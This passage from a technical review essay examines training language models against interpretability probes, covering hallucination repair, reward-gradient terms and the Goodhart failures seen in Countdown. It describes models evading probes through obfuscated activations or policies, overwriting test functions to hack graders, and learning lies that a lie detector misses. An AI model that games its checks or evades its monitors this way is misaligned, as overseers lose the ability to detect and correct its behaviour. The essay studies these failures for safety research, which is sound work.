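The comparison also leaves out the Gemini labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, which takes about a million requests. It then graded about 660,000 repairs. If each request cost one search fee, as in the estimate above, this labelling would have cost around $58,000. With that included, the first training run would be five to six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout.

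The ninetyfold saving applies to later runs that reuse the probes. This is still a strong argument for probe-based rewards, since developers rarely train a model just once. They could also combine the two methods, as Prasad and colleagues suggest, by using the probe for most cases and running a search when the probe's score is uncertain.

### Limits of the result

After training, Gemma almost never kept a claim that the classification probe had flagged, even when the claim was supported. Before training, it had kept between 29% and 44% of the supported claims that the probe flagged by mistake. The published rules give no reward for keeping a claim, and the data for the two reward probes came entirely from claims that Gemini had marked as unsupported, so the model had no incentive to keep a flagged claim. It learned to repair whatever the probe flagged without learning to judge whether the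 flag was right. In a deployed system, almost every false alarm would then lead the model to withdraw or change a supported claim.

Some repairs caused more trouble than the original error. In one answer, the model invented a businessman in its account of *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, and the repair suggested that the case didn't exist. In another, about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model discussed the case, said it knew of no such case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues found failures like these in about 3% of answers. They expect a stronger model and training with inserted repairs to solve the problem.

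A bigger concern is that Gemini both produced the labels for the probes and graded the final results, using much the same prompts and search tools. If it tends to accept a particular kind of bad repair, the probes may learn to reward that kind, the policy may learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as an improvement. In the Siemens example, the model repaired its claim by writing that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005. Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction because the year was wrong, but a reader could easily conclude that the Commission had never blocked the deal. The team manually checked more than 500 examples from the labelling process but didn't publish an error rate. Grading by a different fact-checker, or by people who hadn't seen Gemini's verdicts, would be a much better test.

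The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model, with training and test questions from the same collection. Hallucination may be an unusually favourable case, because web searches can provide millions of labels. Prasad and colleagues want to try the method on sycophancy and on unnecessarily long code or reasoning, but an independent standard for judging sycophancy would be harder to find.

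Goodfire ran the evaluation itself and has a commercial interest in the result. It now sells Silico, a platform for training and debugging models. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the platform includes an agent that plans and runs experiments. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam describes users working on projects such as rescuing a failed reward-training run by editing the model's weights. Balsam also reports that Goodfire has repeated another of its methods, Predictive Data Debugging, on models the size of Kimi K3 and GLM, which are much larger than the Gemma model in this experiment. That method examines which concepts a set of training data activates in a model, so that developers can filter the data or adjust the reward before training reinforces something they don't want. This work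 shows that interpretability can guide the training of large models, but it doesn't test whether the hallucination result would hold for them.

Balsam says the wider evidence on training against probes is mixed, since models evade the probe in some cases but not others. He and Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, acknowledge in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* that their methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

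## Does it matter how the probe's score reaches the weights?

Prasad and colleagues gave the training algorithm only the probe's score, which they computed on a frozen copy of Gemma. They could instead have used an algorithm that works out how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights directly, since the model's weights determine the activations that the probe reads. Training would still aim for a high score, but the model could then reach it without changing what it writes.

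### The output term and the activation term

Take a single prompt. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, y for one possible output, and π_θ(y) for the probability that the policy gives it. Let h_θ(y) be the activations that the model computes when it processes y, and r(y, h_θ(y)) the reward, which here is the probe's score. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · r(y, h_θ(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The weights affect both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

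∇J = Σ r · ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) · ∇_θ r

Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, both terms are averages over outputs sampled from the policy, which we write as E:

∇J = E[r · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇_θ r(y, h_θ(y))]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general version of this formula. One part, which we can call the output term, makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The other, the activation term, holds each output fixed and changes the activations behind it so that the same text scores higher.

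The output term needs only the reward's value, while the activation term needs its derivative. Schulman and colleagues note that estimates based on values alone tend to be noisier, which is one reason training by reward is slow.

Suppose the model can answer a question with either a supported claim, which the probe scores at 0.8, or an unsupported one, which it scores at 0.2. One weight, a, sets the log odds of the unsupported claim. It starts at 0, so the probability p of that claim is 50%. Another weight, b, affects only the activations behind the unsupported claim, and raises its score to 0.2 + b. It also starts at 0. Then

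J = (1 − p) · 0.8 + p · (0.2 + b)

output term, for a: p(1 − p) · (0.2 + b − 0.8) = 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15

activation term, for b: p = 0.5

If the algorithm moves each weight by 0.4 times its gradient, a falls to −0.06 and b rises to 0.2. The model now makes the unsupported claim 48.5% of the time, only slightly less than before, but the claim's score has doubled. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Without the change in b, it would have risen only to 0.51.

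After four such steps, the probe scores the unsupported claim at 0.97, higher than the supported one, and the model still makes the unsupported claim 47% of the time. From then on, even the output term favours the unsupported claim. With only the output term, four steps would have brought the rate down to 44%, and it would have kept falling because the gap between the scores would still be 0.6. These numbers are invented, but in general the activation term removes the incentive to change the outputs as it closes the gap between the scores of good and bad ones.

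### Three ways to use the score

| Arrangement | Output term | Activation term | How the average score can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiate through the probe | kept | kept | new outputs, or new activations behind the same outputs |
| Use the live score as a plain reward | kept | dropped | new outputs, or accidental shifts in activations |
| Use a frozen copy's score as a plain reward | kept | zero | new outputs only |

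In the first arrangement, the algorithm follows the full gradient. A simpler version adds the probe's score to the loss on a fixed set of texts, which leaves only the activation term of the gradient.

In the second case, the probe reads the model being trained, but the algorithm treats the score as if it came from outside the model. The algorithm therefore omits the activation term, even though the score depends on the weights and the term is part of the full gradient.

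In the third case, the activations come from a copy with fixed weights θ₀. The reward r(y, h_θ₀(y)) doesn't depend on θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero, and a given text always gets the same score however much the policy changes. Ordinary reward models work this way too. A comment on the forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on a network's last activations.

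The post also discusses whether to retrain the probe as the model changes. If the probe is retrained and the algorithm differentiates through it, each new probe finds whatever trace of the concept is left, and training then pushes the activations away from that trace. The post's author worries that this would eventually produce a model whose concepts no probe can easily read. If the probe stays fixed, people can probably train another one afterwards to read them.

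*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three arrangements with a different internal score, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Performance collapsed when the score was optimised directly. The score worked well as a live reward, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems without any answers reached 61.2% on a maths test, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained on correct answers. But when the score came from a frozen copy, the policy learned, after about 100 updates, to append to its answers an easy problem that it had already solved. This raised its average confidence, and its accuracy collapsed.

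A frozen copy gives the policy a fixed target, and any text that fools it once will keep doing so. In the hallucination experiment, checks on readability and relevance made such texts harder to use. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for their model than evading the probe, but add that more optimisation could change this.

The live reward may have looked stable only because of the length and settings of Zhao and colleagues' training runs. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a model on live self-certainty alone, and the model ended up answering everything with templates about 100 tokens long. Self-certainty is also a special case because it is calculated from the output probabilities. Making any output more likely tends to make the model more confident, so the output term can inflate the score by itself. A probe on a middle layer isn't automatically linked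 to the output in this way.

### Obfuscated activations and obfuscated policies

Each term can satisfy the probe in a different way while the unwanted behaviour continues. With obfuscated activations, the model behaves the same way but its activations no longer trigger the probe, as when b rises in the example. An obfuscated policy changes what it writes so that the behaviour continues in a form the probe scores as acceptable. The policy that appended an easy problem similarly changed its text to satisfy the score.

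A model can get a better score for an unsupported claim by changing its activations or by writing text that the probe scores wrongly. Experimenters can tell which happened by running the same text through the trained model and a frozen copy of the original, then applying the same probe to both. If the claim gets a bad score in the original and a good one in the trained model, the activations have changed. If it gets a good score in both, the wording is causing the probe's error. Both can happen at once, and the comparison then shows how much each contributes to the improvement in the score.

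### Why the output term ignores a rotation

Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Suppose we rotate everything the layers write to the stream, and rotate the weights they use to read from it in the same way. The two rotations cancel, so every layer computes what it did before and every output keeps its probability. But the activations now point in a different direction, so a probe that wasn't rotated with them gives a different score.

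Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, h = (2, 0), and the probe's weights are w = (1, 0), so the probe's weighted sum is 2. A later layer applies the weights (3, 1) to the same activations, which gives 6. If the activations and the layer's weights both rotate by a quarter turn, they become (0, 2) and (−1, 3), and the layer's result is still 6. The probe's weights are still (1, 0), so its weighted sum falls to 0.

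Training could move the weights along a gradual rotation of this kind. The rotation doesn't change any output's probability, so ∇log π_θ(y) has no component in that direction for any y. The output term multiplies this gradient by the reward, so it has no component there either, whatever the reward. The activation term generally does, because the rotation changes the probe's score.

The KL penalty compares output probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a rotation of the activations that leaves those probabilities unchanged. A developer who differentiates through the probe therefore can't rely on the penalty to prevent such a rotation.

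Normalisation layers limit which changes leave the outputs alone. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Rotating the stream preserves its size, but stretching some directions more than others doesn't, and would usually alter the outputs. Some models also subtract the average of the stream's coordinates, which leaves only rotations that preserve that average. Gemma 3 also normalises what each layer writes, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, so its weights can't reproduce most rotations exactly. But the argument applies to any change of weights, rotation or not, that moves the probe's score and leaves the outputs alone, such as writing to a part of the residual stream that later layers ignore.

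The argument also assumes the exact gradient. Common training algorithms such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so their steps can have a small component along a rotation. But the output term does not steer that component towards fooling the probe.

### Weaker uses of a probe

A probe can influence training without its score becoming the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other, and a probe can choose which one is preferred. DPO doesn't differentiate that choice, so no gradient passes through the probe to the activations it reads. If the developers label a fixed set of answers in advance, the policy also can't keep generating new outputs until it finds one the probe scores wrongly. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained easier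 to detect inside a model after this preference training than after training with an ordinary classifier. Where detection got worse, fitting a new probe largely restored it.

A probe can also pick out training data to remove. During DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. In *probe based data attribution*, Goodfire used a probe to flag the data responsible, removed it and retrained the model. By its own measure, the harmful behaviour fell by 63% with no loss of general performance.

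*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, used one probe in several of these roles. Its 0.5-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, a task where a program can check every answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. This did not change the model's weights, so the model could not adapt to the probe.

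The same probe failed badly as the only reward. Its average score reached 0.99 within 100 steps, while the checker's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The paper attributes this to the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, but the algorithm never differentiated through the probe. It used the probe's score as a plain reward, read from a copy of the model that it reloaded every round. The policy raised the score by filling its outputs with the style of a careful solution.

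Two intermediate designs avoided the collapse. One multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The other sampled eight rollouts per problem, kept the four that the probe scored highest, and rewarded those with the checker alone. The probe still affects what the model learns in this second design, because discarding a rollout removes its contribution to the output term, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the design as selection without a gradient signal. The average number of answers the model attempted per problem fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Neither design improved accuracy by a clearly significant amount.

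The weakest use is as a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. If the baseline c doesn't depend on the sampled output, its average effect on the gradient is

E[c · ∇log π_θ(y)] = c · Σ ∇π_θ(y) = c · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the example with two claims, ∇log π for the weight a is +0.5 for the unsupported claim and −0.5 for the supported one. Both are equally likely, so any constant cancels out.

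Yeung and Ramaswamy propose a baseline equal to the probe's average score on the other rollouts for the same problem. This satisfies the condition, which Schulman and colleagues state more generally: a baseline may depend on anything that the sampled output doesn't influence. Using a rollout's own probe score would violate this condition. The effective reward would then be the checker's score minus the probe's, and training would favour correct answers that the probe scores as wrong. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't test the baseline in training. It also requires a separate reward, so it can't help with behaviour that only the probe can measure.

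### The dispute over detached probes

In 2026 researchers disagreed about how much protection comes from "detaching" a probe, which means using its score as a reward without differentiating through it. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper on training against deception probes, argued that detaching the probe puts no direct pressure on the model to disguise its activations. A critic replied on a forum that reinforcement learning exists to optimise things that have no usable gradient, so detaching the probe would only slow the optimisation. The critic thought the experiments looked good because they were short, and also objected to separating the policy from its activations, since the activations are part of the network that produces the outputs. Defenders of the paper answered that the pressure falls on outputs and reaches activations only indirectly, and one of them gave the rotation argument.

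The defenders are right that training by reward puts direct pressure only on the text. It can only favour something that varies between rollouts of the same prompt. The weights are fixed at any one step, so rollouts with the same text produce the same activations and earn the same score.

But the critic is right that this leaves plenty to exploit. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains a lie that the probe misses. Prasad and colleagues scored 32,768 repairs per step, so about three such rollouts would appear in each step. If each step raised their odds by 5%, they would make up half of all rollouts after 189 steps. The failure in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment took fewer steps, and a detached probe didn't prevent it.

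The complaint about short experiments also has some support. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. With every method, performance rose and then fell, so early gains are poor evidence of later ones. The methods differed only in when the fall came, which depended mostly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. These rewards reinforce whatever the model already favours, which a probe trained on outside labels need not do, so the result doesn't show that every probe-based reward will fail eventually.

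Both sides are partly right about activations. The same weights produce the outputs and the activations, so an update that changes what the model writes will usually shift its internal concepts too. In the two-claim example, suppose the live score is used as a plain reward and each fall of 0.1 in a happens to raise b by 0.05. When a reaches −1.2, b is 0.6 and both claims score 0.8, so the output term is zero. Training then stalls with the model still making the unsupported claim 23% of the time. A frozen copy would have kept scoring that claim at 0.2, and the rate would have continued to fall.

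This drift has no built-in tendency to fool the probe, and it could just as well have widened the gap. But if it happens to hide some unwanted outputs from the probe, a live score will reward them and training will make them more common. So the indirect route can matter even though the gradient never passes through the probe.

Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for a change of this kind by steering along the probe's direction before and after they used the probe as a reward. Before training, this did no better than steering along a random direction. After training, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with the random one. They take this as a sign that training made the probe's direction partly control the model's answers. The evidence is weak, because the difference is about eight answers out of a hundred, and most of it arose because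 the random direction lowered accuracy.

One participant in the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* thought the detached version might even be worse, because evasion learned that way would generalise to more probes. That is plausible for an obfuscated policy. Text that passes for honest may fool any probe that relies on the same cues, including a new one on a frozen copy, while activations that have only moved away from one direction may still be easy to read along another. However, an obfuscated policy has to evade the probe through the text it writes, where people can look for signs of it. The post treats how hard it is to break a probe without gradients as an open empirical question.

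## When does a higher probe score not mean better behaviour?

A probe can give text a misleadingly good score even when the text conceals nothing. For example, some probes only predict whether a model will succeed at a task, and training the model on their scores can still make it worse at that task. The student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy is the most detailed example. It shows how this failure can happen, but its reward experiments used only one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so they can't establish how common the failure is.

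### A probe for correct arithmetic

Yeung and Ramaswamy used a task called Countdown, in which the model has to write an equation that uses each of three or four numbers once and equals a target. They first trained the model with rewards from a program that checked its answers, then fitted their probe to the activations at the end of its reasoning, just before it answered. On 406 new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for a probe fitted before the reward training.

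The model showed no sign of withholding better answers. It often gave several answers in one rollout, and in 490 cases it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. A second probe was fitted to the activations at the answers. Its score followed whichever answer the model was giving, averaging 0.86 at the first and 0.15 at the last.

Choosing the best of 16 finished answers by the first probe's score raised the small model's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The same method raised the accuracy of a model three times larger by 8.6 points. When the small model answered only the highest-scoring half of the problems, it was right 98% of the time.

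Yeung and Ramaswamy made the probe's score the only reward in two runs of 100 steps. The first run started from the model that had already trained with the checker, and the checker's average score fell by 25 points. The second started from the model before that training. Accuracy on new problems, counting only the first answer in each rollout, fell by 31 points in the first run and by 22 points in the second, from 29.0% to 7.3%. The probe's score and the checker's stayed close for the first 30 steps of the first run. But the checker's score was never more than a point above its starting value at any reported step, so even before the collapse the reward hadn't taught the model any arithmetic.

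The second run had trained the model to write like a careful student. Given the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, the model wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "let me", "therefore" and "this works", appeared in each rollout. At least three kinds appeared in 15% of rollouts from the model trained with the checker and in 100% of those from the second run. The correlation between this count and correctness was 0.32 in the first model and 0.03 in the second.

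The paper concludes that the probe had picked up the style of correct solutions along with their correctness. That is likely, but the phrase counts don't quite establish it. A correlation of 0.32 is far too weak to produce an AUROC of 0.98, so on ordinary rollouts the probe must have picked up much more than these phrases. In the checker-trained model, 12.5% of wrong rollouts and, by implication, about 17% of correct ones already contained three or more kinds of phrase, which is a small difference. A more direct test would be to add the phrases to wrong solutions, run them through the unchanged model and see whether the scores rise.

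Before this training, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along a random one. After the first run, it did 8.3 points better than random steering at one strength. A different direction, which also predicted correctness but was not used in the reward, had no such effect. However, if Yeung and Ramaswamy again used 97 answers per condition, the standard error of the 8.3-point difference is about 6 points. Before training, they had counted a 7.2-point difference the other way as no effect.

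### Goodhart's law for probes

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise the measure. This can happen to a probe partly because experimenters measure its accuracy by calculating AUROC on outputs that the model already writes. Suppose that one in 1,000 wrong outputs has a style that the probe always scores at 1. These outputs can lower the AUROC by at most 0.001, which an ordinary test would hardly detect. But a policy that wrote only such outputs would earn the full reward and get every answer wrong.

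A probe that works well for choosing the best of 16 outputs can still work very badly as a training reward. If one output in 1,000 has the misleading style, about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain one, so the style can spoil at most 1.6% of the choices. Reward training has no such limit, because each update starts from a policy that already writes in that style a little more often.

A KL penalty could have restrained the policy, but in Countdown it was tiny. At the end of the first run, the reported divergence was 0.37 and β was 0.001, so the penalty was about 0.0004, while the average reward had risen by 0.54.

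### Sparse features in maths and robotics

A cleaner internal signal might make a better reward. Developers could reward only the features of a sparse autoencoder that seem relevant. Features are the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, the documentation for one such autoencoder, reports a 2026 comparison on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its developers compared right and wrong answers to 50 problems and selected ten features that were more active on right answers and ten that were more active on wrong ones. They also calculated a raw direction by difference of means. On 100 new problems, the correlation with correctness was 0.54 for the features and 0.51 for the raw direction.

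They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with three different rewards. All three included a check of the final answer.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 74% |
| Answer check plus sparse features | 76% |
| Answer check plus raw direction | 65% |

Accuracy before training was 64%. The developers consider the 11-point gap between the two internal signals their strongest evidence for sparse features. They think the raw direction also carried information about difficulty, length and style, which interfered with learning. But the test had only 100 questions. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the gap is

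√(0.76 × 0.24 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 points, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. Using the same questions in every run could make the comparison more precise than this. On the other hand, the developers trained each version only once, and another seed might have changed the order. The features also came from layer 18 and the raw direction from layer 13, so the experiment can't show that the autoencoder made the difference. Compared with the answer check alone, the features gained two questions.

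A later run with the features reached 83% on a larger test, but the developers report no matching run with the answer check alone. Their steering experiments are a better reason for caution about which features to reward. They first chose features active around words such as "however" and "let me". Amplifying five of these lowered accuracy by 8 points on 50 problems, and they concluded that the features represented the rhetoric of reasoning, not the computation. Yeung and Ramaswamy give a similar explanation for their probe.

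An internal score can also be unhelpful when the model isn't trained on it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested rewards based on sparse features in Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The features were related to the task, its stages and, in a small pilot, its outcome. The experimenters sampled several sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest reward. Its reward was well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot completed its task in one of four trials, compared with all four for the unmodified model.

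Choosing sequences at random, or by the score of random features, also succeeded in one trial of four. So the selection procedure itself seems to have disrupted the robot, and using the chosen features did not offset the disruption. In Countdown, by contrast, optimising the score made the model worse. The estimate is also very rough, with only four trials per method. If the two methods were equally good and their trials independent, then given five successes in total, the unmodified model would still have four of them about 7% of the time.

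### When reading the output is enough

Before using a probe, developers should compare it with the simplest check of the text. In 2026 an experimenter trained another 0.5-billion-parameter model to evaluate sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, using a grader with a deliberate bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the exploit, so training could not reinforce it. The experimenter then made the sums longer, put the wrong answer that the grader would accept in the prompt as a hint, and included an example of copying it. Within about five steps the model was copying the hint every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

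A probe on the model's activations detected the exploit with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint detected it perfectly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, the probe was barely better than guessing at predicting the exploit, with an AUROC of 0.565 on the activations at the end of the prompt.

The experimenter tried to produce a less obvious exploit by requiring the model to show several steps of working. The model did the arithmetic instead of learning to disguise the copied number with false working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. In this task, the exploit was either obvious in the output or absent. A probe may be more useful where nobody can easily recompute the answer, but this experiment tested only one small model on one artificial task, so it can't establish how often that happens.

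### What was different about hallucination?

Prasad and colleagues also trained a model on probe scores, and their model did become better at repairing false claims. Several differences from Countdown could explain this, but experiments have tested only some of them.

| Possible explanation | Countdown | Hallucination | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the concept | AUROC 0.98, but probably mixed with style | AUROC 0.94 for the probe that flags claims | Partly, on other tasks |
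| Other terms in the reward | None | Readability, relevance and limits on the score | Yes, in Countdown |
| Where the probe runs | A copy updated every round | A frozen copy of the original | Not for these probes |
| Amount of training | 100 steps | 360 steps | Not separately |
| Difficulty of the wanted behaviour | The model must solve the problem | The model can admit that it doesn't know | Partly, on coding problems |

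**Quality of the concept.** The more accurate probe was the one that failed, although the 0.94 belongs to a probe that selected claims for repair and didn't supply the reward. Whether the policy can find a pattern in a probe's mistakes matters more than the probe's accuracy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model and ten seeds per set-up. The model could pass coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. A monitor, either a probe or a separate language model, flagged suspected cases, and the model lost reward for each flag. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy.

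The size of the rewards helps to explain this. A solution earned 0.5 for running and 3 more for passing the tests, and a flag subtracted 3. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, overwriting the tests earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. But if all the cases the monitor misses share a style, the model can adopt that style and keep the full 3.5. Accuracy still matters, because with a monitor that is right 70% of the time and makes random errors, overwriting earns 1.4 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.65.

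Better training data can remove some of these patterns. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the exploit from earlier runs. It suppressed the exploit even in runs with new seeds, although the model's activations in those runs still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Prasad and colleagues' data may have had a similar advantage. Most of Gemma's attempted corrections were wrong, so their probe's training data included many failures written in the same form as the successes. Their attention maps also show that the reward probes concentrated on names and the relations between them. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in the same neutral prose before fitting a probe, but they didn't try it.

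**Other terms in the reward.** Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the checker's. A polished wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 then earns only 0.099 (0.99 × 0.1), less than the 0.3 (0.3 × 1) earned by a plain correct answer with a probe score of 0.3.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward training, recommends the same structure. In its example, developers added rewards for good habits to the reward for correct answers, and the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. According to the guide, changing the weights on the rewards would only have moved the problem, so its solution is to give the extra rewards only when the answer is correct.

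Multiplying the probe score by another reward term protects the model only if that term measures what the developers want. Yeung and Ramaswamy say their safer designs matter even more for tasks without a checker, but all of those designs use a checker. The extra terms in the hallucination reward didn't check facts. They could block unreadable or evasive repairs, but a fluent false correction could pass, so they couldn't do what the checker did in Countdown.

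Other reward terms can also encourage the behaviour that a probe is supposed to prevent. In a second task, Wong and colleagues rewarded biographies for accuracy, quality and the number of facts, and the model learned to invent facts. A penalty from a hallucination probe had no effect at first. An improved version reduced the inventions by only 9%, compared with 86.2% for the best language-model judge. The probe had detected 68% of cases in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to invent facts. Gemma's training did not reward the model for adding more claims. That may be why a hallucination probe worked there, though the models, probes and training data also differed.

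Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't repeat their experiment with the probe running on a frozen copy of the model. Freezing might have prevented some changes in the activations, but it probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because the model had also changed its text. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which used self-certainty as the reward, the frozen copy was the version that failed.

**Amount of training.** In the first Countdown run, which used batches of 128, the probe's and checker's scores had clearly diverged by step 40. Gemma trained for 360 steps with 32,768 repairs per step, and the share of errors it fixed was still rising at the end. So the failed run was much shorter, although the number of steps is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Within a single run, more training can turn a gain into a loss. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that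 accuracy rose and then fell substantially when self-certainty was the only reward.

**Difficulty of the wanted behaviour.** When Gemma didn't know a fact, it could still earn a fairly good reward by withdrawing the claim. The Countdown model had no such option, and learning stock phrases was probably much easier for it than learning to solve more problems. Wong and colleagues found that difficulty matters when the loophole is in the grader. Without a monitor, their model learned to overwrite the tests in every run on hard coding problems. On an easier set, where the untrained model could already solve about half the problems, it did so in only 60% of runs, and the exploit took hold about 70 steps later on average. A similar test for probes would use the same Countdown probe as the reward on easy and hard problems, to show whether the model still learns the phrases when it can already do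 most of the arithmetic.

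## Does training against a probe for lying or cheating remove the behaviour or hide it?

The model in the Countdown experiment gained nothing by deceiving anyone. Developers are more likely to want a lie detector in training when the rest of the reward favours lying, for example because raters can't tell a convincing falsehood from the truth. A model trained this way can avoid the detector's penalty by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which happens and could get either result by changing a few settings.

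### A lie detector for the raters

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each containing a list of facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question about one of them, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one example, a faulty filter has made an entertainment app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one says that nothing has happened and adds that usage is up 12%. A reply counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the assistant's facts, so anyone who can see those facts can check whether a reply is deceptive.

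They used 5% of the examples to train a linear probe on activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and kept another 5% for the final tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.993. For the remaining 90%, they simulated two kinds of rater. Cheap raters miss lies and prefer them to the truth. Expensive raters spot lies and reject them, but see only the replies that the probe flags. An undetected lie therefore gets a reward of 2, the truth gets 1, and a detected lie gets −1.

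A standard formula turns these rewards into the chance that a rater prefers the truthful reply:

P(truth preferred) = exp(reward for truth) / (exp(reward for truth) + exp(reward for lie))

For an undetected lie, this gives e / (e + e²) ≈ 0.27, so the lie wins 73% of the time. For a detected lie, it gives e / (e + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88, so the lie wins 12% of the time. (The paper's text puts the second figure at 5%, which would be right if the two rewards differed by 3 instead of 2.)

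Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama on these preferences with two methods, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). DPO learns directly from the fixed pairs of replies. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that samples several replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. GRPO's rewards came from a reward model trained on the preferences, so the policy never received the detector's own score. Both methods started from a version of Llama that had learned to imitate the preferred replies and that seldom lied.

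### How many lies the detector has to catch

The share of lies the detector catches depends on its threshold. When Cundy and Gleave allowed it to flag 0.1% of truthful replies by mistake, it caught about 68% of lies. When they allowed 1%, it caught about 91%, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful replies.

With GRPO, a detector that caught 95% of lies led to a policy that lied in 8% of its test replies, while a detector that caught 57% led to one that lied in 93%. The lying rate changed abruptly between these extremes. Policies lied more than 85% of the time when the detector's true positive rate was below a threshold, which different parts of the paper put at about 60%, 70% or 75%. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so its mistakes could account for some of the 8% but not for most of the 93%.

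The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70%, raising the penalty's weight, β, brought the share of lies towards zero, and lowering it below 0.05 produced policies in which about 90% of replies were undetected lies. When the true positive rate was about 90%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could rely on a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models tends to use ever smaller values of β.

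They repeated the GRPO experiment on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. All three sizes rarely lied when the detector caught over 90% of lies, but at lower detection rates the results were too noisy to show a trend. The detector worked better on larger models, with an AUROC of 0.981 for the smallest and 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter model that they didn't train further. However, a larger model might also need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection, so it is unclear whether scale would help.

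The starting model seldom lied, so the honest policies show that a good detector can stop raters from teaching a model to lie, but not that it could make a habitually lying model honest.

### What a lie earns

If the detector catches a lie with probability t, the lie earns on average

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

The truth gets a reward of 1, so lying gets more only if t is below 1/3. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore be more than enough to discourage lying, since the average lie would get only 0.29. By the formula above, raters would also favour the lie in only 38% of pairs at that rate. Yet the policy lied 93% of the time. It must have learned to tell lies that the detector caught much less often than the average lie in the dataset.

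An example shows how few such lies the policy needs to begin with. Suppose that 90% of a model's replies are true, 9% are lies that the detector catches 95% of the time, and 1% are lies that it catches 10% of the time. The detector's true positive rate on this model is 86.5%, which looks respectable. For the usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is known exactly:

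new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

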